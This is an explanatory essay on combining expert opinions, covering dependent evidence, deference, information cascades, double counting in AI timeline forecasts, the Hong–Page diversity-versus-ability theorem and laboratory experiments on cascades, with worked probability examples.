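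Probabilities can behave more strangely. A reader starts at 50%, and two experts who started there too each tell her that a claim is 70% likely. If they relied on exactly the same evidence, she should also say 70%. If their evidence was entirely separate, she should multiply their likelihood ratios of 7/3, which takes her to 84%. But suppose that both had read a famous report that justifies 80%, and that each then found a separate reason for doubt and came down to 70%. The report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each reason for doubt has a ratio of 7/12. Counting the report once and both reasons for doubt gives

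$$4 \times \frac{7}{12} \times \frac{7}{12} \approx 1.36$$

which is a probability of 58%. Both experts say 70%, and together their evidence supports less than either of them believes. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives a general result of this sort: if forecasters use different information accurately, a method that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast will never make full use of what they know.

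### When dependent reports are worth more

*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) uses an example in which two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The reader starts with a 50% credence in sabotage, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. If Bailey sees Campbell's report before she writes her own, her chance of error falls to 10% when he is right and rises to 40% when he is wrong.

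Suppose that the reader has seen only Bailey's report, which says sabotage. Bailey is right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

so the reader goes to 84%, when an independent Bailey would have taken her to 80%. If Campbell's report then turns out to say that there was no sabotage, she should still side with Bailey. The probability that Campbell is wrong and Bailey right is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, and the probability that Campbell is right and Bailey wrong is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. That puts sabotage at 60%, whereas two independent experts who disagreed would cancel out and leave her at 50%. Bailey knew Campbell's view and rejected it, which tells the reader more than a disagreement between people who never compared notes.

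If both experts say sabotage, the reader's probability of sabotage rises to 90% with the dependent pair and 94% with an independent pair, because agreement is weaker evidence when one expert has seen the other's answer. Overall, though, this reader is better off with the dependent pair. She is right 84% of the time if she always follows Bailey, but only 80% of the time with the independent pair, who disagree on almost a third of cases and leave her to guess.

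The advantage depends on how Bailey uses Campbell's report. If she copied him half the time and otherwise worked alone, her chance of error would still be 10% when he was right but 60% when he was wrong. Her own accuracy would then be 80%, no better than before, and a disagreement would again leave the reader at 50%. The advantage requires Bailey to be good enough at noticing Campbell's mistakes, which is the ability Goldman asked for in a second expert. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, that under suitable assumptions a dependent report supports a claim more strongly than an independent one when it is the only report so far or when the other report contradicts it, but a unanimous statement meets neither condition.

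Even agreeing reports can be stronger evidence when they are dependent. Pilditch and colleagues discuss work by Bovens and Hartmann on measuring devices that may be unreliable. Suppose a sensor has a 20% chance of being perfect, and otherwise gives a positive reading at random one time in five. Two positive readings from the same sensor have a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with about 5 for one positive reading from each of two such sensors, because repeated positives from one sensor are also evidence that it isn't giving random readings. If each sensor instead has a 50% chance of being perfect, two sensors are better, with a ratio of 36 compared with 26 for one. Two readings from one sensor are better evidence than one reading from each of two sensors only when the reader had little reason to trust the sensors beforehand.

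### Where the formula fails

The effective number can overstate how much a group's agreement should move a reader, even when we know the correlation between the group's errors. The advisers who shared evidence in the previous section had a competence of 0.62 and an error correlation of 0.11, so the formula gives a limit of $1/0.11$, or about nine independent experts. Unanimous agreement among nine independent experts with that competence would take a reader from 50% to about 99%. But the advisers' shared evidence can never justify more than 80%, so unanimous agreement among any number of them should move the reader less than unanimous agreement among three independent experts.

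The formula fails here because a correlation describes pairs of experts, while unanimity depends on how the whole group's judgments go together. Groups of eleven from the previous section's three cases, which have nearly the same competence and correlation, show how much this matters:

| Source of the correlation | Likelihood ratio if all eleven agree | Reader goes from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence misleads on one question in five | 4 | 80% |
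| Each expert follows an equally competent leader a third of the time | 23 | 96% |
| Competence is 0.51 on two thirds of questions and 0.85 on the rest | 216 | 99.5% |

For all three groups, the formula gives an effective number of about five independent experts, which would make the reader 93% confident. In the first group, unanimity mostly shows which way the shared evidence points. In the third group, the experts almost never all agree except on easy questions, where they are nearly always right, so their agreement is as strong evidence as that of eleven independent experts.

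The formula works better for estimating how often a majority of the first group is right. It gives 77%, the accuracy of a majority of nine independent experts, and the advisers' majority approaches 80%. The close match is partly luck, because the formula also gives 77% for the other two groups, whose majorities approach 62% and 100%.

The formula is better justified for numerical estimates, because if errors are jointly normal and average zero, their variances and correlations fully describe them. Normality is plausible when many small influences add up, as they might for the engineers. It is less plausible when everyone relies on one argument that is either sound or unsound, as may be the case for some views about AI risk. The shared error is then either zero or large, so the group's estimates cluster around the truth or around some other value.

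A further difficulty is that readers often hear only a summary. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, to their thunderstorm example. He has spoken to Alex and Jessie, and the listener hears only from him. How much his forecast is worth depends on whether he realised that the other two had seen the same weather report. A probability model can't calculate that value until its builder specifies how Danny responds to what he hears. Similarly, someone who reads only an expert panel's conclusion has to judge how well the panel allowed for its members' shared sources.

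## Deference and information cascades

Most people hold their beliefs about technical subjects because somebody they trust does, just as Danny, who had no weather report of his own, took his forecast from someone he trusted. Deference means adopting or moving toward someone else's view because they hold it, whatever their reasons. It can make a person's beliefs much more accurate, but it can also make a group's agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

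Goldman argues in *Experts* that a follower who is just as likely to agree with a claim when it is false as when it is true adds no evidence for it. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and they can be hard to recognise. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, describes a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam, but rolls a die for each question and writes the opposite of her answer if he gets a six. If Beth is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, Chad is right on 70% and disagrees with her on one in six, so he looks like a decent student who works alone. If an independent student with Chad's record agreed with Beth, a reader's confidence in her answer should rise from 80% to 90%, but Chad's agreement should leave it at 80%, because it shows only that he didn't roll a six.

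Another of Barnett's characters, Dawn, asks three friends who work separately and adopts whichever answer most of them gave. If each friend is right 80% of the time, Dawn is right about 90% of the time, so someone who could ask only one of the four should ask her. But someone who has already heard all three friends learns nothing from Dawn, because their answers determine hers.

### What a careful follower adds

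Few real people follow others as mechanically as Chad does. Barnett was replying to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argued in 2013 that a rational person who relies on somebody else will check the answer for mistakes, or at least consider whether its source is reliable. Coady made a similar objection to Goldman, using the example of people who are bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging which forecasters to trust. Alves and Posselt discuss this example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*.

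Both kinds of care can add evidence. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. He agrees with her every time she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, and raises the reader's confidence in her answer from 80% to 89%.

Now suppose that Chad vets Beth instead of checking her answer. The reader thinks she is equally likely to be a strong student, who is right 95% of the time, or a weaker one, who is right 65% of the time, so the reader starts out 80% confident in her answer. Chad copies 80% of the strong students he considers and 20% of the weaker ones, and otherwise leaves the question blank. If he copies Beth, the probability that she is strong rises from 50% to 80%, and the reader's confidence in her answer again rises to 89%.

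One checker is therefore worth as much as one vetter in this example, but larger numbers of them are not:

| Followers who agree with Beth | If they copy regardless | If each catches half of her mistakes | If each vets her first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 93% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 95% |
| No limit | 80% | 100% | 95% |

People who vet Beth can never raise the reader's confidence above 95%, because even strong students are sometimes wrong. Checkers have no such limit if each has an independent chance of catching each mistake. But if they all catch the same half of the mistakes, the reader's confidence stays at 89% no matter how many checkers there are. This could easily happen with a well-known argument about AI if everyone who examines it thinks of the same few objections.

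Barnett adds that a check which never changes an answer provides no more evidence than a copy. When Chad vets Beth, the evidence he gives the reader is his good opinion of her. If the reader already knew that opinion, it would make no difference whether Chad then copied her answer or fell ill and missed the exam.

Lackey went further and denied that dependence makes an extra opinion worthless among equally rational people. Barnett's counterexample to this involves people judging the sex of chickens. One person goes by a chicken's head movements, and millions go by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If the one person says "female" and the millions say "male", an outsider should think the two about equally likely. Everyone is equally rational, and the millions may never have met, but their judgments count as one because anyone who knew one of those judgments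 could have predicted the rest. This seems right, and it means that a reader who has ruled out copying still has to ask about shared methods.

The value of vetting depends on what information the followers have. In a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) accepts Coady's view that climate scientists are good judges of which colleagues to trust, but rejects his claim that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Coady reasons that people pass on the rumours they find plausible, so implausible ones die out. Alexandra replies that people judge plausibility by what they already believe, so a group with false beliefs will spread false rumours that fit them. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but in a workplace some people know the facts and everyone can learn who is reliable. People who work on AI risk often know one another too, but nobody has yet been proved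 right or wrong about extinction. They have to judge reliability in other ways, such as by shorter-term forecasts or by how good someone's arguments seem to them.

### How a cascade forms

Even careful people can all make the same mistake if they see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can happen when people rationally follow earlier choices, so that their own choices no longer reveal their private information. Economists call this an information cascade.

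In a hypothetical example, farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer first runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. She can see what the farmers before her decided but not their trial results. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and has only her own trial to go on, so she plants if it was good. Everyone can tell from her choice how her trial went.

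Bob goes second. If Ann planted and his trial was also good, he plants. If she planted and his trial was bad, the two results cancel exactly, so he tosses a coin.

Carol goes third and sees that Ann and Bob both planted. Ann's choice has a likelihood ratio of 2. Bob's is weaker evidence, because he may have had a bad trial and tossed a coin. Given that Ann planted, he would plant with probability 5/6 if the seed is better and 2/3 if it is worse, a ratio of 5/4. The two choices together have a ratio of 5/2, so before considering her own trial, Carol gives a 71% probability that the seed is better. A bad trial lowers that only to 56%, so she plants anyway.

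Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have planted whatever the result of her trial. He therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. He plants too, as does everyone after him. Likewise, if Ann and Bob both reject the seed, everyone after them rejects it. If Ann and Bob make different choices, their trials must have had opposite results, which cancel out, so Carol is in the same position Ann was.

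It is now possible to work out how often a cascade is wrong. Ann and Bob both choose correctly with probability

$$\frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{5}{9}$$

and both choose wrongly with probability

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{2}{9}$$

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ, and the next two farmers face the same probabilities. A cascade starts sooner or later, and the probability that it is a wrong one is

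$$\frac{2/9}{5/9 + 2/9} = \frac{2}{7}$$

This agrees with Bikhchandani and colleagues' general formula, which gives the probability of a correct cascade as $p(p+1)/[2(1-p+p^2)]$ when each private signal is right with probability $p$.

A farmer who ignored her neighbours would be wrong 33% of the time, and one who followed a thousand neighbours in a cascade would be wrong 29% of the time. If she could have seen all their trials, she would almost certainly have been right. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 5/2, only a little more than the 2 from a single trial. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten farmers is $(2/9)^5$, or less than one in a thousand.

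Nobody in the line has reasoned badly. Carol does the best she can for herself by following Ann and Bob, but this hurts the people behind her, who never learn how her trial came out. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that a slightly better-informed leader can make this worse. If Ann's trial were right 68% of the time, Bob would follow her even when his own trial disagreed. Everyone would then be right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for later farmers in the ordinary version. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which let junior judges vote before they knew what their seniors thought.

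### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of a million people can still depend on the choices of only two. If a public trial, no more accurate than a private one, indicates that the seed is bad, the ratio falls from 5/2 to 5/4. The next farmer will then plant the seed if her own trial was good and reject it if her trial was bad. Her choice again reveals the result of her trial, so the cascade ends. In this example, a public trial that was right only 57% of the time would be enough to do this.

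The cascade that forms after one breaks can still be wrong, but repeated public evidence makes a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person when private signals are right 75% of the time. It was 81% with no public information, 86% if one public signal arrived on average per thousand people, and 98% if ten did.

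They mention a real case that may fit, in which growers in a New Mexico village took up hybrid corn. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers thought it tasted worse. The reversal was fast, but the growers had eaten the corn themselves, so the case doesn't show that they had been ignoring private information.

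Other kinds of conformity are harder to break than cascades. People may agree because dissenters get punished or because they like to fit in, and these pressures grow as more people join. The response to one good public experiment could therefore be a rough way to tell why researchers agree about AI. The experiment should change many minds if they agree because of a cascade, but it might change very few if they agree because dissent would damage their careers.

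### Showing more than a choice

The farmers learn little from seeing only whether their neighbors planted the new seed. Suppose that each farmer instead posts on her gate her probability that the new seed is better. If Ann and Bob both have good trials, Ann posts 67% and Bob posts 80%. Carol then posts 89% if her trial was good and 67% if it was bad. She plants the seed either way, but Dan can work out her result from the number she posts, so no information is lost and no cascade can start.

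Stated confidence levels reveal people's private evidence only if the levels are fairly fine. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which signals are right 70% of the time and people lose more the further their answer is from the truth. If the only possible answers are 0%, 50% and 100%, the first person says 50% whatever her signal was, because an extreme answer is too risky, and everyone after her does the same. If she could answer only 0% or 100%, her answer would reveal her signal. Similarly, if a researcher's own work moves her estimate of AI risk from 10% to 11% and she rounds it to 10%, her colleagues learn nothing about that work from her estimate.

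In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number between 0 and 1, and they still copy one another. Only the exact right number earns a reward, so someone who thinks a predecessor may have found it has no reason to choose a nearby number instead. Whether people copy one another depends on whether their choices respond to small changes in what they know.

A reader learns more from people's reasons than from their confidence levels. If the farmers published their full results, a reader could also see which trials overlapped, but publishing would not remove an error that all the trials shared.

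### Double counting

Unlike the farmers, researchers can explain themselves and change their minds, so pure cascades are probably rare among them, although experimenters have produced cascades in the laboratory. Double counting seems a more likely problem. Suppose four colleagues all start at 50% on a claim, and only Eve has any evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4. She says 80%. Frank trusts her and also says 80%. Grace hears both, treats their views as independent, and multiplies 4 by 4 to reach 94%. Henry hears all three and multiplies 4, 4 and 16 to reach 99.6%. All four have reported their beliefs honestly, but Eve's evidence is still the only evidence they have.

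They could have avoided this by stating their own impressions, meaning what each would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, before adjusting for what others believe. Eve would have said 80%, the others would have said they had no view of their own, and all four could have settled on 80%.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this worry about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk.) The post's author suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves, and that all of the community's knowledge might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Ten was only an illustration, since the author had not counted. If people treat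 each other's timelines as independent impressions, they will be overconfident and may think the question is nearly settled. People who mostly talk to one another may also converge on similar dates for no good reason. The author asked readers to fill in a survey to find out whom they really defer to.

A commenter on the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain capability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had also heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The forecast came true about a year later. The dozen people were right to listen to Hassabis, but anyone who counted their opinions as a dozen independent forecasts would still have greatly overestimated the evidence.

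Another commenter described "anti-deference", in which members of the community reject a claim because a well-known sceptic, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, made it. Someone who automatically believes the opposite of what Marcus says depends on him as much as someone who automatically agrees with him, and adds as little independent evidence. The same is true of a sceptic who dismisses AI risk because of who believes in it.

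Own impressions are also harder to isolate than the example of Eve suggests. A person's own impression can take other people's arguments into account if she finds them convincing. But one commenter thought that people often deceive themselves about what convinced them. They hear a technical argument for short timelines from somebody impressive, who may have left out the counterarguments, and adopt the conclusion. They believe that the argument persuaded them when it was mostly the speaker's standing. If this is common, many people in a community could sincerely report own impressions while still mostly deferring.

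### Whom to defer to about AI

Members of the effective altruism community have also argued about how far to defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments for AI risk and has thought about it for longer than almost anyone. His defenders say that very few people can produce new ideas of this importance, and that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record. Critics reply that an original thinker may not be an accurate forecaster. They add that the first person to believe something may have noticed what others missed, or may just be quick to believe dramatic claims, and is likely to be attached to his own theory.

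These positions are partly compatible, because originality is a reason to take someone's ideas seriously and accuracy is a reason to adopt their probabilities. People who already take AI risk seriously mainly still need to settle the probabilities, since a 5% risk and a 99% risk call for very different decisions.

Yudkowsky's defenders also point out that much of the community has moved toward his views over time. On Goldman's test, this is evidence only to the extent that people would have been less likely to move if he had been wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk before he came to take it seriously. He had shown that he was willing to disagree, so his change of mind should count as some evidence for Yudkowsky's views. The agreement of someone who joined when those views were already prominent, and never seriously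 considered rejecting them, should count for much less. There is some sign that people respond to Yudkowsky's beliefs as well as his arguments. His very pessimistic 2022 post about humanity's chances caused a strong reaction even though it contained few new arguments, but people can react strongly to a belief without adopting it.

### The case for deferring

Most people have no good alternative to deference. As Goldman notes, a novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, especially when another expert disputes both. Suppose a person is right about such questions 60% of the time and knows an expert who is right 90% of the time. Relying on her own judgment instead of deferring to the expert would make her wrong four times as often.

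Experts also have reason to defer to one another. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that someone who trusts her own judgment because she is careful and well informed must, to be consistent, trust other people who are equally careful and well informed. Someone who refuses is ignoring evidence. But if every expert defers in this way and then reports the resulting opinion, outsiders may count the same evidence several times.

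Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, suggests that experts can let one another's opinions influence what they believe while keeping those opinions out of what they say as experts. A doctor giving a second opinion, for example, may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately gives her colleague's view a lot of weight. Dellsén thinks it is valuable for experts in general to speak this way, because their agreement is then a better guide for everyone else.

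An expert who reports her own impression will tend to have a worse record than a colleague who reports what he believes after deferring, because beliefs that draw on everybody's evidence are usually more accurate. If people then defer to whoever has the best record, they may end up following experts who deferred to others and overlooking those who supplied the evidence.

Wright disputes Dellsén's proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable. One objection is that Dellsén equates autonomy with probabilistic independence, which people who work alone can still lack. Wright agrees that autonomy is valuable, but argues that this is because it allows a greater variety of critical viewpoints and so makes a mistaken consensus less likely. On this view, ten researchers who each think through AI risk alone are much less useful if they all think about it in the same way.

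## Whether a diverse group beats an able one

If people who think alike tend to share mistakes, it might be worth choosing a group for its variety, even if its members are somewhat less skilled. The best-known argument for this is in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which found that a team of randomly selected problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individual ones. Hong and Page explained that the best performers in a large pool become similar to one another, and that this hurts the team more than their ability helps it. The slogan "diversity trumps ability" has since appeared in arguments about university policy, medicine and democracy, often without the conditions that Hong and Page attached.

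### Searching a ring

The finding came from a computer simulation of 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height between 1 and 100. Each point represents a possible solution to a problem, and its height represents how good the solution is. A solver has three step lengths, such as (3, 7, 12). It checks the point 3 steps ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then tries 7 steps, then 12, then 3 again, until none of its steps takes it any higher. Its score is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can reach a higher point.

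In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with steps of 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different solvers. Over 1,000 random rings, teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.5, while teams of nine random solvers reached 94.8 and won 97.6% of the time. On one of the rings they list, all nine of the best solvers used steps 4 and 12, and the team had only five different steps in total, whereas nine random solvers will usually have about eleven of the twelve.

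The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced the result but doubted this explanation. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she pointed out that randomness often improves algorithms, whether or not anyone calls it diversity. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random team. But that measure compares two lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many different steps as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. Coverage therefore seems to explain the result better than diversity by Hong and Page's measure, since a group can score high on that measure and still have few methods between its members.

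### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. A tiny example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows the idea. There are four possible solutions, and three solvers (the names are added here) who each know a few ways to improve them:

| Current solution | Value | Ivy moves to | Jack moves to | Kim moves to |
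|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Ivy is the best solver, with an average of 0.75 over the four starting points, while Jack and Kim each average 0.69. If Ivy starts at a, she gets stuck at b. Jack can't leave a, but he can get from b to c, and from c Ivy can reach d. Together they find the best solution from every starting point. Jack and Kim together average 0.81, because they can always get at least as far as c, so Romaniega's claim that a team without Ivy cannot outperform her in this example seems to be a slip.

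The theorem extends this to any finite number of solutions and solvers, under these conditions:

- All solvers rank the solutions in the same way, one solution is best, and no two are equally good.
- Solvers never replace a solution with a worse one, and a solver who has stopped gets no further by trying again.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
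- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- Team members take turns until nobody can make an improvement.
- There are unlimited identical copies of every solver, a random draw can produce any of them, and the teams can be as large as necessary.

It then follows, with probability one, that for some team size and some larger pool, a random team will beat an equally large team of the pool's best members.

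Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. The first team is recruited by rolling the die fifty times and adding a copy of whichever solver comes up. It almost certainly includes all six solvers, so it always finds the best solution. The second team is the best fifty from a pool created by 10,000 rolls. The best solver will have come up far more than fifty times, so this team consists of fifty copies of her. By assumption, the copies do no better together than she does alone, so the theorem effectively compares all six solvers with one solver who sometimes fails.

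On this reading, the result follows almost directly from three of the conditions: the best solver is imperfect, adding copies of her doesn't help, and somebody can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. Probability theory is needed only to determine who is on each team. Thompson calls the theorem trivial for this reason. Romaniega adds that under the same conditions a large enough random team is always unanimous and right, unlike real committees.

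The copies matter most when people apply the theorem to hiring. Hong and Page described an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and is deciding whether to hire the twenty highest scorers or twenty at random. They said their conditions could favour the random twenty. But the top twenty of 1,000 real applicants are different people, who can divide the work and correct one another. Once the model excludes copies, the theorem no longer guarantees that the random team wins.

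Page replied to Thompson in 2015, mainly about a counterexample of hers in which two solutions tie for second place and the solvers can only swap one for the other. He said that it broke a condition in his book *The Difference* that some solvers can always find something better. Romaniega answers that the book doesn't state the condition that way, while Grim and colleagues think that Page had already dealt with the problem. The dispute matters little, since everyone agrees that the theorem holds once ties can't block progress. In *Making the Difference*, an article for managers, Page instead emphasizes that tools can achieve more in combination than separately. Ivy and Jack are an example of this claim, which Thompson's criticism doesn't undermine. The theorem can't establish that the best people in a real field resemble copies of one person, because it assumes this.

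Romaniega shows how much depends on the assumptions by proving a theorem with the opposite conclusion. He compares an able group with a diverse one. In the able group, nobody makes a solution worse, but the members are much alike, and at most points only one of them can make progress. The diverse group has many more ways to make progress, but one member makes one particular solution worse. If one person reverses another's change, the group is in disagreement and has to stop. Under this rule, the able group always reaches the best solution, but the diverse group sometimes doesn't. Romaniega doesn't claim that real groups work like this. His result depends on the stopping rule, much as Hong and Page's depends on copies, because the diverse group would also reach the best solution eventually if it could carry on after a disagreement.

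### When expertise carries over

On a random ring, being the best solver is mostly luck. Every top solver on one ring used steps 4 and 12, but none of the top nine on the next two rings used either. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, a longer version of the paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports that solvers' scores on two random rings had a correlation of only 0.16. A solver's success on one ring is therefore such a weak predictor of her success on the next that it hardly makes her an expert.

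They therefore made the problems smoother. They gave random heights only to points some distance apart and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring solutions were about equally good. The correlation between scores rose to 0.89 when the average distance between these points was 1, and to 0.98 when it was 4. Solvers with a step of 1 now did well everywhere because they could climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12 helped them jump across valleys.

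Random teams lost their advantage at a distance of about 4. Beyond that, teams of the best solvers did slightly better. At a distance of 6, they reached an average height of 76.0, compared with 75.6 for random teams. Grim and colleagues conclude that diversity wins mostly where the best performers aren't really experts. Their figures fit this only roughly, since random teams were still ahead at a distance of 2, where the correlation was already 0.96.

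Other changes helped the random teams. At a distance of 8, they again beat the similar experts when solvers could use steps of up to 24, because the larger range included more methods that the experts lacked. The random teams also gained when the relay was replaced by a tournament, in which everyone searches at once and the whole team continues from the best point anyone has found. In tournaments, teams of nine did best with three or four top solvers and the rest random.

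With so many reversals, no one can use the simulations to decide how to staff a particular committee. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, goes further and concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. The models do show that diversity can beat ability when a method that is weak alone works where the stronger ones fail.

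### Spread and accuracy in estimates

Voting and estimating involve no search, so diversity must mean something else there. In a vote, it can mean statistical independence. In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) calculates how much competence a group can give up in return for depending less on an opinion leader. Suppose voters are 40 percentage points more likely to support the right answer than a wrong one, and follow the leader 10% of the time. Following the leader only about 4% of the time would improve the group's worst-case guarantee as much as raising the 40-point margin to 50.

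For numerical estimates there is an exact result, which Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the estimates, $c$ their average and $\theta$ the true value. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their estimates. To prove it, write each person's error as $(s_i - c) + (c - \theta)$ and square it:

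$$(s_i-\theta)^2 = (s_i-c)^2 + 2(s_i-c)(c-\theta) + (c-\theta)^2$$

When we average over everyone, the middle term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero, and rearranging the rest gives the result. The result requires no assumption about independence or competence, and it implies that the average is never worse than the individuals are on average.

Suppose that a battery catches fire at 150 degrees and three engineers estimate 140, 155 and 170. Their average is 155, which is 5 degrees too high. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, with an average of 175. The squared distances from 155 are 225, 0 and 225, with an average of 150, and 175 minus 150 is 25, the square of 5. The same calculation for some other sets of estimates shows when spread helps:

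| Estimates | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 155, 170 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 160, 155, 170 | 175 | 39 | 136 |
| 125, 155, 185 | 625 | 600 | 25 |
| 140, 155, 200 | 875 | 650 | 225 |

In the second row, the engineer who said 140 says 160 instead. She is still 10 degrees out, but now on the same side as her colleagues, so the spread shrinks and the average is almost 12 degrees too high. Individual error is the same in the first two rows, so the row with more spread has the better average. In the third row, the spread is four times as large as in the first, but individual error has grown by the same amount, so the average is no better. In the last row, one engineer makes a much worse guess, which increases the spread and leaves the average 15 degrees out.

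The political theorist Hélène Landemore has written that a unit of extra diversity reduces a group's error as much as a unit of extra ability. Romaniega explains that the formula doesn't support this, though it seems to, because the spread of the estimates changes only when the estimates themselves change, and that usually changes the individual errors too.

### Who would improve a panel on AI risk?

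Three panellists put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 5%, 10% and 30%, an average of 15%. The variance of their estimates is about 117 squared percentage points. If extinction doesn't happen, the panellists' squared errors average 342, while the squared error of the 15% estimate is 225. If it does happen, the figures are 7,342 and 7,225. Averaging reduces the squared error by 117 in either case, so the panellists' disagreement doesn't show whether 15% is too high or too low.

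Estimating a risk also differs from the search that Hong and Page modelled, in which everyone can see when a new point on the ring is higher. Nobody on the panel can see whether 8% is a better estimate than 12%, so the members can't take turns and keep only the changes that help, and a bad argument can make the estimate worse.

Some of the panel's work does resemble a search. If the panel examines a plan for containing a powerful AI system, a security engineer may find a way for it to escape that the AI researchers missed, and they can then check it themselves. She can help with that task by succeeding where they are stuck, even if her own estimate of AI risk would be poor.

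A newcomer's accuracy matters more when she contributes an estimate, but perhaps less than people expect. In the earlier example, ten like-minded experts had errors with a correlation of 0.7. Adding an unbiased outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would improve the simple average even if her typical error were almost four times as large as theirs.

An economist could be an outsider of this kind if she estimated the speed of AI progress from, say, how firms adopted earlier technologies. If she instead took the AI researchers' dates as given and worked out the effects on wages, she might be very useful to the panel, but her agreement about the dates would add no evidence for them.

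A sceptic also needs a method, such as checking how earlier predictions about AI turned out or testing whether dangerous behaviour seen in a laboratory also occurs in ordinary use. Someone who would answer 0% whatever the evidence only shifts the average. If ten panellists average 20%, adding him lowers the figure to about 18%, which improves the estimate only if they were too worried. A committed pessimist would likewise raise the average on a panel of sceptics.

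## Experiments on how people weigh repeated and shared opinions

Carol, the third farmer in the cascade example, plants the new seed even though her own trial went badly, because two neighbours planted it before her. Economists have put thousands of people in her position to see whether they would do the same.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), participants took turns guessing which of two urns was being used. Each privately saw a draw from the hidden urn, then guessed publicly, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses gave later participants reason to follow them.

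This is weaker evidence of careful reasoning than it seems, because someone who ignores others will often agree with them anyway. After Ann and Bob have both planted, there is a 57% chance that Carol's trial is good too, in which case she plants whether or not she has thought about her neighbours. Only people whose private information contradicts the earlier choices reveal which rule they are using. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested whether rational updating causes the cascades. It found little support for this, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better.

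Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A rational player should abandon her own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against it were higher than 2:1. When following others against one's own signal was the better choice, most decisions were mistakes. Weizsäcker calculates that players in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

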